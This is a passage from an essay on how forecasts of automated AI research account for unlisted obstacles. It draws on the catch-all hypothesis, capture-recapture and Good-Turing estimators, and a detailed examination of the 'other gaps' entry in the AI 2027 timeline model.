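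The AI project created some work of this kind. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and their team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs.

New work won't necessarily be an obstacle, because AI may learn to read the logs too, perhaps faster than it learned the older tasks. So this argument is a good reason to expect any list of tasks to go out of date, but not to expect the missing tasks to be slow.

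### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with theories, since scientists can test only the theories that somebody has thought of. The problem is easiest to see in Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a theory T and evidence E, it gives

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / [P(T) × P(E | T) + P(not T) × P(E | not T)]

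Here P(T) is the probability of the theory before the evidence, and P(E | T) is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. A well-defined theory usually determines P(E | T). P(E | not T), the probability of the evidence if the theory is false, is harder to determine. *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism* (Titelbaum, 2022) uses general relativity as an example, since it is unclear what experimental results to expect if all we know is that general relativity is false.

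Scientists usually have several theories to compare, and they also need to account for the possibility that all of them are wrong. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this possibility the catch-all hypothesis. It covers every theory nobody has proposed, including major future discoveries. Salmon concludes that the probability of the evidence under the catch-all is "totally intractable", because estimating it would require guessing how science will develop.

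*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who assumes that 1% of dishes carry salmonella in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. A careful kitchen would produce this result with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and a careless one with probability 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, she should now think the kitchen about three million times more likely to be careless than careful. But even a careless kitchen would rarely produce five positives, so she considers other explanations and realises that her test strips may be contaminated.

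Suppose she had set aside 1% for "some other explanation" before the tests. The probability of that entry should now be about 98% if the explanations it covers made five positives certain, and zero if they made five positives impossible. She can't tell from the words "some other explanation" where in that range the probability should be, but the relative probabilities of the two listed kitchens are the same in every case.

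Salmon divides the formula for one listed theory's probability by the formula for another's, which cancels out the part containing the catch-all. Scientists can then say which of the two theories is doing better without estimating anything about the unknown ones, but not how probable either theory is overall.

### Unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists cannot be relied on to think of the right theory in time, so the catch-all may not be harmless. As Buonocore, Margoni and Pero explain in *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (2023), his argument starts from the fact that scientists often choose a theory by eliminating its rivals. This is reliable only if the correct theory was among the candidates. Stanford then points out that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without having thought of a reasonable alternative that a later generation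 adopted. He infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking alternatives too.

In nineteenth-century optics, for example, the main candidates were that light is a wave and that it is a stream of particles. David Brewster discovered that some gases remove very narrow bands of colour from sunlight, and complained that the wave theory could not explain them. The particle theory could not explain them either. The explanation came from the twentieth-century physics that replaced both theories. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all (the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is right) already looked very strong in Brewster's day.

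One of the main replies to Stanford is that the failures of individual scientists do not imply a failure of science as a whole, because one scientist may think of what another misses. Ruhmkorff's *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* examines two attempts to answer this objection and rejects both. It also argues that Stanford has not shown that today's accepted theories are likely to have plausible alternatives that nobody has conceived.

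The reply has some merit for lists of obstacles. Pooling different specialists' lists would have filled the gap on electricity, for example. But it cannot help with work that does not exist yet, or with a weakness that no agent has got far enough to show.

### How obstacles differ from theories

Stanford's warning about elimination applies to these forecasts. A forecaster who argues that research will be automated once AI has reliability, memory and good judgement is eliminating obstacles from a list, and the conclusion follows only if the list includes every important obstacle.

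The food inspector had reason to look for a new explanation because the evidence was surprising under both of the old ones. Similarly, if AI overcame every obstacle on a forecaster's list and research went no faster, the forecaster would have good evidence that the list was missing something. This only works if the forecaster has said in advance how much faster research should go, because otherwise there is no expectation for the result to contradict.

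Several obstacles to automating research can exist at once, whereas rival scientific theories exclude each other. If the wave theory of light is right, its rivals are wrong, so the probabilities of all the candidate theories must add up to one. A shortage of computing power, however, does not make bad judgement any less likely, and both can hold up the same project. Finding one obstacle therefore gives no assurance that it is the only one.

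This also means that forecasters cannot use Salmon's solution, in which a scientist choosing between two theories needs to know only which is better. Knowing that AI will master coding before judgement gives a forecaster the order of two events, but the date when research is automated depends on everything that has to happen first, including anything the comparison left out.

In another respect, unlisted obstacles are easier to deal with than unconceived theories. If an unconceived theory turns out to be true, the accepted theory is false, but an unlisted obstacle may barely matter. Nobody had listed the missing system directory in the AI project, for example, and it caused no lasting trouble. History can be evidence that unlisted obstacles exist without being evidence that they cause long delays.

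### Does "anything else" make a list complete?

Adding "anything else" to the end of any list of obstacles makes it complete, because that entry covers every obstacle not named. The statistician Leonard Savage recommended doing this with lists of hypotheses in a discussion published in 1962, which Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. Savage admitted that the probability of an observation given "something else" would be vague, but thought that "something else" would usually be very improbable.

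George Barnard, another statistician, said that nobody knows the probability that a penny comes up heads given the hypothesis "something else". Dennis Lindley tried to help Savage by giving the unlisted hypotheses a probability of ε, the letter mathematicians use for a very small number. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1 and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance".

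Barnard was right about this, and his objection is more serious for forecasts. Someone might expect AI to clear every named obstacle in three years. If "anything else" contains nothing important, the forecast remains three years. If it contains an obstacle that will take another ten years to clear after the others are gone, the forecast should be 13 years. The list has the same wording and is logically complete in both cases.

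Even people who accept the catch-all disagree about its probability. Savage thought it should usually be very small. Salmon reports that Shimony wanted it fairly high, because experience has shown that science is difficult. Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Shimony preferred not to give it a number, and they agree with him. Adding a catch-all does not settle these disagreements, which are about how hard science is and how good scientists are at guessing.

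The entry also means something different on each list. Suppose two forecasters both give "anything else" a 20% chance of causing a long delay, but only one has listed electricity by name. They have given the same number to different sets of obstacles, so averaging their answers would make little sense. Barnard raised the same difficulty about probabilities that statisticians had calculated from different sets of hypotheses.

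No one can remove the "anything else" entry from a list of obstacles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a doctor who allows for "some unknown disease". When researchers discover a new disease, it gets its own entry, and the last entry then covers only the diseases that are still unknown. Likewise, a forecaster who adds energy supply to a list of obstacles narrows the "anything else" entry but still has one.

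The entry is a useful reminder that the named obstacles may not be the only ones. Forecasters can also put a number on it by judgement, and psychologists have run experiments on how well people do this. But the number needs some basis outside the list. Shimony, in *Vindication*, gave a related warning about experiments: if suspecting some unspecified bias is enough to undermine every check, scepticism blocks all inquiry. A sceptical forecaster could likewise use an unspecified obstacle to justify any delay they wanted.

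### Testing whole projects instead

The best reply to all these arguments is that a forecaster may not need the list. If an AI repeatedly completes research projects of some kind from start to finish, no obstacle prevents it from doing that kind of project, even if nobody ever named the obstacles it overcame or avoided. A failure, by contrast, usually reveals only the obstacle that stopped the run.

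The word "repeatedly" matters. If an AI completes two randomly chosen projects of a certain kind, the true failure rate for that kind could still be as high as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. After 30 successes without a failure, the limit falls to about 10%. This calculation is valid only if someone reports every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many to a conference and mention only those that get in.

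A good test also needs someone who can tell whether the project succeeded. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Kirgis and colleagues avoid this inconsistency by having the AI's project graded by people who have already spent months on the same question, a design they call a shadow evaluation. These graders may favour their own approach, though.

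Success would show only that the AI can do the project with the help it received. In the AI project, people supplied the question, patched the software, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft.

Success at six-day projects also would not show that AI can manage a six-year programme. In larger projects, errors have more time to accumulate and more coordination is needed, so obstacles may appear that never arise in small ones. Testing AI on larger projects could settle this, but each test would take longer and cost more.

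Other fields may have different obstacles, such as the wait for physical experiments. JS Denain and Anson Ho criticise forecasts in which automated AI research soon leads to nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), they argue that such forecasts often rest on AI becoming more capable and lack serious analysis of how hard these technologies are to build.

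An AI that can complete research projects may not speed up research as a whole. It may work no faster than people, or its results may pile up while people check them. By Amdahl's law, slow steps elsewhere would limit the overall gain. Conversely, agents that fail these tests could still speed up progress at leading AI companies a great deal if most of that progress comes from improving measurable scores. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of it depends on open-ended research.

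### Forecasting from the difficulty of the task

An AI can pass a whole-project test only once it can do the work, so a pass comes too late to help forecast the date. In October 2026, Epoch AI still answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research. A forecaster therefore has to make claims about abilities that AI does not have.

Erdil argues that AI's current abilities are a poor guide to its future progress. He made the argument in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts don't necessarily reflect the organisation's views. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. He extrapolated from their answers and estimated that reaching it would take a century or more. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do. The table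 left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, all of which were prominent abilities of AI by 2025.

A list can omit future abilities as well as future obstacles. A forecaster who adds time for unknown obstacles but subtracts none for unknown advances will tend to predict dates that are too late. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are good evidence for Erdil's view. He had expected scientific reasoning to be relatively easy to automate, on the grounds that evolution has given people much better methods for seeing and moving than for doing science.

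Erdil instead starts from the human brain, which shows that a physical system can do every mental task people do. He lists what should be enough for a neural network to match it: about as much computing power as a brain uses, as much training computation as a brain performs by the age of 30, as much data as a person encounters, and a good enough learning algorithm. In 2025, he thought AI developers could already meet all of these conditions except the learning algorithm for most tasks.

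Erdil then estimates how long it might take to find the algorithm. The search so far has used perhaps 10³⁰ basic arithmetic operations, at the high end of his range. Evolution's search took at most about 10⁴⁵, which is 15 more factors of ten. If the algorithm is equally likely to be found at any of those 15 factors, and total computation grows a thousandfold by the end of the decade, developers will cover three of them and have a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

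Erdil's forecast doesn't list AI's limitations, but it still depends on a guess about the unknown. "A good enough algorithm" covers every ability AI lacks, named or unnamed, much as "anything else" would in a list. Erdil gets a probability by assuming a distribution for how hard that algorithm is to find. If the search could take no more than 10³⁶ operations, the same calculation would give 50% instead of 20%. The forecast also leaves out scarce inputs such as laboratory time, because a brain is evidence of what thinking can achieve, not of how quickly an experiment can finish.

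Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level. Many research tasks have moved into that group since he wrote in March 2025, so forecasters can now measure how fast AI is improving at them. Progress is harder to forecast on tasks that AI still cannot do at all.

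## Can the number of missing obstacles be estimated from the lists themselves?

When several people separately list the same kind of thing, the overlap between their lists gives some indication of how many items they all missed. Nearly identical lists of obstacles suggest that few are left to find, and the number probably grows as the overlap shrinks. Ecologists, statisticians and software engineers have turned this idea into formulas.

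### Two lists and their overlap

Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count the marked fish in it. If the fish have mixed, the marked share of the second batch should be about the same as the marked share of the whole lake. With A fish in the first catch, B in the second and N in the lake,

overlap / B = A / N, so N = (A × B) / overlap

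where the overlap is the number of fish caught both times. The method is called capture-recapture. It is known to be biased for small samples, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) points out, so statisticians often use a version by Chapman that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result.

To use the formula on obstacles, a forecaster treats each expert panel's list as a catch. In an invented example, one panel names 20 obstacles to automating research and another names 15, with 10 on both lists. The formula gives 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 obstacles in all. The panels have listed 25 different ones between them, so five are missing. (Chapman's version gives 29.5 in all, which is hardly different.)

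Now suppose both panels had read the same report, and the second panel therefore named two more of the first panel's obstacles in place of two of its own. The overlap is now 12, and the formula gives 25 obstacles in all. The panels have listed 23, so the estimate of missing obstacles is two, less than half what it was, even though the actual number of obstacles is the same.

Specialisation has the opposite effect. If one panel knew mostly about AI's abilities and the other mostly about chips and electricity, the overlap might be only five. The formula would then give 60 obstacles, 30 of them missing. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a real case. Researchers searched a mathematical work for citations by label and then by name. Authors need only one or the other, so just 21.4% of the citations by label also turned up by name, and this small overlap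 inflated the estimated total.

### Obstacles that only one or two people name

Separate interviews provide more detail than two panels because the interviewer can record how many people named each obstacle. An obstacle that only one person named was nearly missed, so many such obstacles suggest that others were missed altogether. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator uses f1, the number of obstacles named once, and f2, the number named twice, to estimate f0, the number nobody named.

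Suppose every obstacle is equally easy to think of and gets λ mentions on average. By the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent events, the numbers of obstacles with zero, one and two mentions should be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Therefore

f1 = λ × f0 and f2 = (λ/2) × f1

The second equation gives λ = 2 × f2 / f1. Putting this into the first gives

f0 = f1 / λ = f1² / (2 × f2)

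If experts name 12 obstacles once and eight twice, the estimate is 144 / 16 = 9 unseen obstacles.

Some obstacles are easier to think of than others. Those that experts named once or twice tend to be easier to think of than those nobody named, so a λ calculated from them is too high for the unnamed ones, and f0 comes out too low. Chao proved that the formula therefore gives a lower limit. *STADS* (2018), which applies the same statistics to software testing, adds that the estimate is unbiased if unseen items and those seen once are about equally easy to detect.

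The estimate also depends on what the interviewer counts as one obstacle. If two of the 12 obstacles named once are the same problem in different words, merging them leaves ten named once and nine named twice, and the estimate drops from 9 to 5.6. A second such merger would lower it to 3.2. This is a serious difficulty for lists of AI's limitations, because one expert's "judgement" may or may not mean the same thing as another's "research taste".

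The Good-Turing method instead estimates the chance that the next mention will be of a new obstacle. If all n mentions are written on cards, and one card is drawn at random and treated as the latest mention, it counts as new only if its obstacle appears on no other card. There are f1 such cards, so the chance is f1/n. (Strictly, this is the chance after n − 1 mentions, as a short proof in *Forking* (2026) shows, but the difference is small when n is large.) If the experts in the example made 60 mentions in all, about 12/60, or 20%, of further mentions should be new, which would be a good reason to continue interviewing.

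### Tests on documents with known defects

These formulas are hard to check when nobody knows the true total. Software engineers have checked them by putting known defects into a document and seeing how many the inspectors find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used eight documents describing what a program should do, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight professionals at a NASA centre had read each document separately. Briand and colleagues combined the readers' results to simulate teams of different sizes, then compared the estimates with the known number of defects.

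Three of the steadier formulas were typically 36% to 52% too low with two inspectors and 28% to 34% too low with three. With four or more inspectors, the best models had typical errors of 5% to 16%. Chao's formulas were closer on average for small teams but occasionally far too high, and one estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true number.

Briand and colleagues tried to correct for this by scaling up the estimates for teams of two and three, using the average error on the other documents to adjust each one. The correction almost eliminated the average error but made the estimates much more scattered. Estimates that had been far too low were still too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high.

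The method usually underestimates the number of defects, but in another experiment that Briand and colleagues discuss, it overestimated, apparently because the inspectors had already found almost every defect. They also cite a study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, with a median error of zero.

All of this happened under much better conditions than an AI forecaster has. The inspectors worked alone, every defect was in the document from the start, and two people checked the reports so that each defect was counted only once. I expect larger errors for obstacles to automating research, where none of this is guaranteed.

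### When do new interviews stop adding anything?

Researchers who conduct interviews often stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* traces the idea to a 1967 book by the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss. Saturation can seem to arrive after only a few interviews. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of care homes, the first interview with a family carer produced 22 new themes and the fifth produced none.

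In *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) found that complete lists take far more interviews. They analysed 1,147 interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits, scary things or the qualities of a good leader. They defined saturation as the point where one more person would add less than one new item. The median topic needed 75 interviews to reach saturation, and only five of the 28 sets of interviews were large enough to reach it.

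When Weller and colleagues kept only the first three answers from each person, the median number of interviews needed to reach saturation fell to 16. There was as much to find as before, but people who give only a few answers tend to give the obvious ones, so the interviewer soon stops hearing anything new. An interviewer who reaches saturation may therefore have found nearly everything or asked too little.

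They also tried capture-recapture on the same lists. For fruits, the first two people's answers implied a total of 45, but the full group of 33 named 62. A model that allowed for some fruits being easier to recall put the total at 73. For fabrics, a simple model of how quickly new items appeared gave a total of 210, while a capture-recapture model that allowed for differences in recall gave 753.

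In 26 of the 28 sets, the first ten full interviews captured at least 95% of the common items, meaning those that a fifth or more of people mentioned. Simulations in Van Rijnsoever's *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation* (2017) gave a compatible result. The number of interviews needed depends more on how likely people are to mention each theme than on how many themes there are.

The interview catalogues of AI's limitations each draw on five to 25 interviews. That is probably enough to find most obstacles that many experts have in mind, but not those that few do. If one expert in a hundred would name an obstacle, 25 independent interviews have only a 22% chance of finding it. Field and colleagues also had only 40 to 60 minutes for 14 core questions, which covered company policy, risks and regulation as well, so participants had little time to list every constraint they could think of.

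### Obstacles with no chance of being named

Differences in visibility can make an estimate badly wrong even when the panels are independent. Suppose there are 60 obstacles. Twenty are obvious, with a 90% chance of appearing on any panel's list, and 40 are obscure, with a 10% chance. Each of two panels will name 22 on average, and about 16.6 will be on both lists. Capture-recapture then gives a total of about 29. The panels have listed about 27 between them, so the formula implies that about two are missing, but the true number is about 33. The overlap comes almost entirely from the obvious obstacles, so it provides little information about the number of obscure ones.

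More elaborate models allow for unequal visibility, but they have to assume something about the items nobody saw. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) notes that a capture-recapture count always depends on an assumption that the data cannot test. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) shows that the total generally can't be estimated reliably when many items have almost no chance of being seen. The paper recommends estimating only the number of items whose chance of being seen is above some threshold.

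For research automation, the obstacles below the threshold may be the most important ones. If agents fail too early to reveal a later weakness, or if nobody yet does the work that will become slow, experts may be unable to name the obstacle, however many are interviewed. Capture-recapture also assumes that the population stays the same throughout sampling, but progress in AI removes some obstacles and creates others.

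These methods therefore give at best a lower limit on the number of obstacles that experts could name today, and even that requires the lists to be reasonably independent. If the experts have read the same sources, the estimate falls further, so it is still a valid lower limit but a less useful one. If they specialise in different areas, the estimate rises, possibly above the true number, in which case it is no longer a valid lower limit.

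### Has anyone tried this on AI's limitations?

No published study appears to have applied these methods to a list of obstacles to automating research. In the closest work, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models to name mathematical theorems and used a refined Good-Turing estimate to predict how many more the models would name if asked a hundred times as often. OpenAI's GPT-4o named 702 theorems, and the estimated total was 1,189. Counting theorems is a much easier problem, because researchers can put the same question to the same model thousands of times and check the answers against reference works.

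Theodoro's survey of related work includes two other uses, one to estimate how complete an AI security audit is and one to count labelling errors with several AI judges. In the second, the ranges were valid but too wide to improve on a simple count.

The published catalogues don't contain the data needed to estimate how many obstacles are missing. Field and colleagues report how many interviews mentioned computing power and data, but not how many constraints came up exactly once or twice, so nobody can calculate Chao's estimate from their paper. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) notes a similar gap in catalogues of language models' mistakes, which give the final number of error types but not how quickly new types appeared as researchers examined more failures.

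A rough calculation is still possible for pairs of catalogues, but it shows how fragile the method is. The entries fall under about eight broad headings, such as reliability and computing power. Owen's interviews cover six of them and the AISI list by Heitmann and colleagues also covers six, with four in common. Capture-recapture therefore gives an estimate of nine headings in all, with one missing. Forethought's interviews cover only computing power and data, neither of which is on AISI's list. For this pair, the basic formula divides by zero, while Chapman's version gives 20 headings, with 12 missing. The estimate of missing headings changes from one to 12 because Forethought asked a different question, which has nothing to do with how many obstacles exist.

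With little extra effort, future interviewers could ask each expert for a full list before showing them anyone else's, press for more answers, and publish an anonymous table of who named what. This would at least make it possible to tell whether experts are close to running out of obstacles they can name.

### From a count to a delay

A forecaster who knew exactly how many obstacles were missing from the lists still would not know how much time to add. In the AI project, the missing system directory and the agents' poor judgement would each count as one obstacle, but only the poor judgement affected the outcome.

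The delay also depends on how long each obstacle takes to clear and whether developers can clear several at once. Suppose nine are missing and each takes two months. They add two months if separate teams can work on all of them at once, but 18 if each becomes visible only after the previous one is cleared. They may add nothing if developers can clear them while waiting for something slower that was already on the list, such as a new power station. A single missing obstacle that takes ten years would matter more than all nine.

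The Good-Turing figure estimates the chance that the next obstacle an expert mentions will be new to the list. A figure of 20% does not mean a 20% chance of a long delay, or that a forecast should be 20% longer. Experts may talk least about the obstacles that take longest to clear.

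## How does a timeline model add time for unlisted obstacles?

A forecaster can guess how long unlisted obstacles will take to clear without knowing how many there are. Lifland and Jurkovic did this in April 2025 in the forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman coders arrive in 2027. They worked with FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that supplied its own estimates. The last entry in their list of remaining obstacles covers anything the list leaves out. Like the other entries, it is given in months, so readers can work out how much it moved the forecast date.

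### The benchmarks-and-gaps model

The forecast contains two models, and Lifland trusted the benchmarks-and-gaps model more. That model starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of automatically scored research-engineering tasks, such as making machine-learning code run faster. The forecasters first estimated when AI would saturate this benchmark, which they defined as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could reach with eight hours per task. At the time, the best AI scored about 0.6. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026, but the forecasters used their own estimates in the model, which covered a wider range of dates. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

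An AI that saturates RE-Bench might still be unable to do the coding at a real AI company, where the codebases are huge, the instructions are vague and nobody supplies a score. The second half of the model covers the remaining gaps. Each milestone adds a new difficulty to those in the previous one, so the gaps come one after another and the forecasters can add up the months. The table gives their central estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with 80% intervals in brackets.

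| Gap | New difficulty | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Well-specified software tasks that take people a month | 18 [2, 144] | 16 [1, 125] | 12.7 [1.7, 48] |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 [0.5, 18] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 11 [2.4, 33.9] |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 [0.8, 45] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 18.3 [1.7, 58] |
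| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 [0.5, 4] | 1.2 [0.5, 3] | 2 [0.7, 5.3] |
| Specialisation | The exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 [0.5, 6] | 0.4 [0.1, 2] | 2.4 [0.5, 4.7] |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 [1, 48] | 6 [1, 36] | 13.5 [4.5, 36] |
| Other gaps | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 [1, 30] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 14.7 [2, 58.8] |
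| Sum | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The entry for other gaps makes up about 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Each named gap has a milestone that would show, at least in principle, that it had closed, but the milestone for other gaps is the existence of a superhuman coder. Nobody could therefore find out that the estimate for other gaps was wrong before a superhuman coder exists.

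### What the lognormal assumes

The model treats every gap except the time horizon as lognormal. Lifland's interval of 1 to 30 months therefore has a median of about 5.5 months, but the average is much higher, because a few very long delays pull it up. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre, so on a logarithmic scale the standard deviation is

σ = ln(30/1) / (2 × 1.28) ≈ 1.33

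and the mean is

median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 5.5 × 2.4 ≈ 13 months

Lifland's allowance for unlisted obstacles therefore has a median of 5.5 months and a mean of 13 months. His distribution gives a chance of about 28% that they add more than a year and about 4% that they add more than five. It gives no chance that they add nothing, since a lognormal quantity is always above zero. These figures follow from the shape of the curve, which Lifland used for almost every gap. He had no data on unlisted obstacles to favour this shape over another, such as one with a large chance of no delay and a small chance of a very long one.

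(FutureSearch's figures don't quite fit the curve. A lognormal with an interval of 2 to 58.8 months has a median of 10.8, not 14.7. The printed estimate combines the answers of two forecasters, which may explain the difference.)

The simulation also draws the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, on the grounds that if one ability turns out to be hard to achieve, the others probably will too. If one gap falls in the slowest tenth of its range, any other gap has about a 47% chance of doing the same, compared with 10% if the gaps were independent. Long delays therefore tend to occur together, which makes very late dates more likely in the forecast.

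This makes sense if the common cause is AI improving more slowly than expected, but it makes less sense for an obstacle such as an electricity shortage, which has little to do with how quickly AI learns to handle large codebases.

### How speed-ups shrink the allowance

The model assumes that AI will increasingly speed up the research that closes the gaps, so the months in the table are not calendar months. Lifland and Jurkovic attribute half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and in their model AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. If algorithmic research goes m times as fast as in 2024, overall progress goes (1 + m)/2 times as fast.

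The multiplier m grows as AI crosses the gaps. If it is m₀ at the start and m₁ when a superhuman coder arrives, then after a share f of the total gap it should be

m = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1))^f

Lifland's median for m₁ was 8.5. Starting from 1.1, the multiplier should have reached 1.87 halfway, making overall progress 1.43 times as fast as in 2024. The original code left out the steps that subtract 1 and add it back, so it gave a multiplier of 3.06 and overall progress 2.03 times as fast. The forecasters later estimated that this error made the median date about nine months too early.

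A rough calculation with the corrected formula shows what happens to the allowance. The forecasters expected AI to speed up algorithmic research by 5% to 60% at the time of RE-Bench saturation, which implies a median of about 17%. With that starting point, Lifland's 42.5 months of gaps take about 26 calendar months. Without the entry for other gaps, the remaining 37 months would take about 22.5. An allowance of 5.5 months thus delays the superhuman coder by a little over three. (This uses only median values and ignores the slower growth in computing power and staff that the model assumes from about 2028.)

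Dividing by the speed-up is reasonable for an obstacle that better algorithms can remove, but too optimistic for one that involves waiting. If the unlisted obstacle is a power station that takes three years to build, AI that writes code faster will do little to shorten the delay.

### Where the estimates came from

The forecasters explained most of the named gaps in some detail. For the feedback-loops gap, Lifland guessed how many months AI would lose without automatic scores, then multiplied that by 2 to 10 because real work is harder to evaluate. He then reduced the result because earlier milestones would have covered much of the difficulty. For the unnamed gaps, he and Jurkovic gave only numbers and a note in the summary table that the entry accounts for "unknown unknowns".

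FutureSearch gave four reasons for its 14.7-month estimate, and they are word for word the ones it gave for the feedback-loops gap. One is that agents rely on automatic scores much more than human experts do. The repetition is probably a copying mistake. If FutureSearch did base both estimates on these reasons, it counted the same difficulties twice, in entries that together account for 33 of its 74.6 months.

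Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch later gave a proper reason for the added time in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. His leading candidate for an unforeseen difficulty is communication between agents. Even on a single well-defined project, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results. This obstacle is plausible, but once FutureSearch had thought of it, they could have listed it with its own estimate and kept the rest of the 14.7 months for obstacles they could not name.

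Estimates for listed gaps could also be wrong, even when they were based on data. Lifland based his estimate of 6.9 months for cost and speed on trends in the price of running AI models. In December 2025, he and Jurkovic wrote in a correction that a better method would have given 0.7 years from one dataset and 1.9 years from another. If the higher figure is right, the original estimate for this gap was too low by about 16 months, nearly three times the median allowance for everything unlisted.

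### Two further allowances

The forecast's second, simpler model extends METR's trend in time horizons until AI reaches the level of a superhuman coder. It has no list of gaps, so forecasters account for possible unlisted obstacles by requiring a longer time horizon. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month tasks from real work could probably automate large coding projects, but he required a horizon of ten years on METR's tests, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He chose the longer horizon mainly because the tests leave out difficulties of real work and the people who set the human times were not the best engineers.

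An upper limit of 1,200 years adds less time than its size suggests. At Lifland's median rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, going from six months to ten years takes 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months. Going from ten years to 1,200 years takes another 6.9 doublings, or about 31 months.

Lifland also gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to

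4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + ... = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

however many doublings there are. On this curve, AI would reach any time horizon at all, even a million years, within 45 months. Someone who worries about unlisted obstacles can't express much of that worry by raising the requirement.

The forecasters also adjusted the final dates by judgement and called the results all-things-considered forecasts. Lifland moved his median from December 2028 to 2030, Jurkovic from 2027 to 2028 and FutureSearch from 2032 to 2033. Lifland's shift was several times larger than the roughly three months added by the model's entry for other gaps, so he made most of his allowance for unknown obstacles outside the model.

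The forecasters made these adjustments to account for geopolitics and the economy as well as missing obstacles. Lifland later wrote, in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, that his instinct had been to lengthen the forecast because of unknown unknowns. Schwarz gives different reasons for FutureSearch's shift: governments might intervene, AI companies might suffer setbacks such as losing a lawsuit, and they might not prioritize superhuman coders. Two forecasters can therefore make similar adjustments while disagreeing about how likely an unlisted technical obstacle is.

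### Does the forecast count the same doubt twice?

The very long required time horizon and the entry for other gaps do not add together, because they belong to separate models of the same date. Within the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the estimates for feedback loops and other gaps overlap somewhat. Lifland's interval for feedback loops runs up to 45 months partly because he might be underestimating work that is "hard to even describe as 'tasks'", and the entry for other gaps also allows for such unlisted work.

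The all-things-considered adjustment could count this doubt a third time, but it also allows for mistakes in the model itself, whereas the entry for other gaps covers only missing abilities. Lifland revised the model in May 2025 to correct such mistakes, which moved its median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change added eight months by better accounting for diminishing returns, the tendency for progress to become harder as researchers use up the easier discoveries. None of the changes added an ability to the list of gaps.

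So the layers overlap less than they first appear to. The greater danger is that forecasters keep the whole adjustment after correcting the mistakes it was meant to cover. When the group published a new model in December 2025, Lifland wrote that he was making a smaller adjustment for unknown limitations because the new model was better tested. He still moved its median from late 2030 to mid-2032, about as far as before, but part of this shift was for a possible shortage of training data. He didn't give separate figures for the two reasons, so readers can't tell whether the allowance for unknowns shrank.

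### The main criticisms

The blogger titotal objected that the forecast had too little theory or evidence behind it to be a basis for major decisions. Many different curves fit the same few measurements of time horizons and lead to very different dates. The estimates for the later gaps are even harder to check, because they concern AI systems that did not exist.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that many curves fit, but argued that the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone, and that people have to rely on some view of the future. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, has to guess how long legal careers will last. They also accepted several corrections from titotal and another reviewer, Peter Johnson. In the time-horizon model, these and a few smaller fixes moved Lifland's median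 for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

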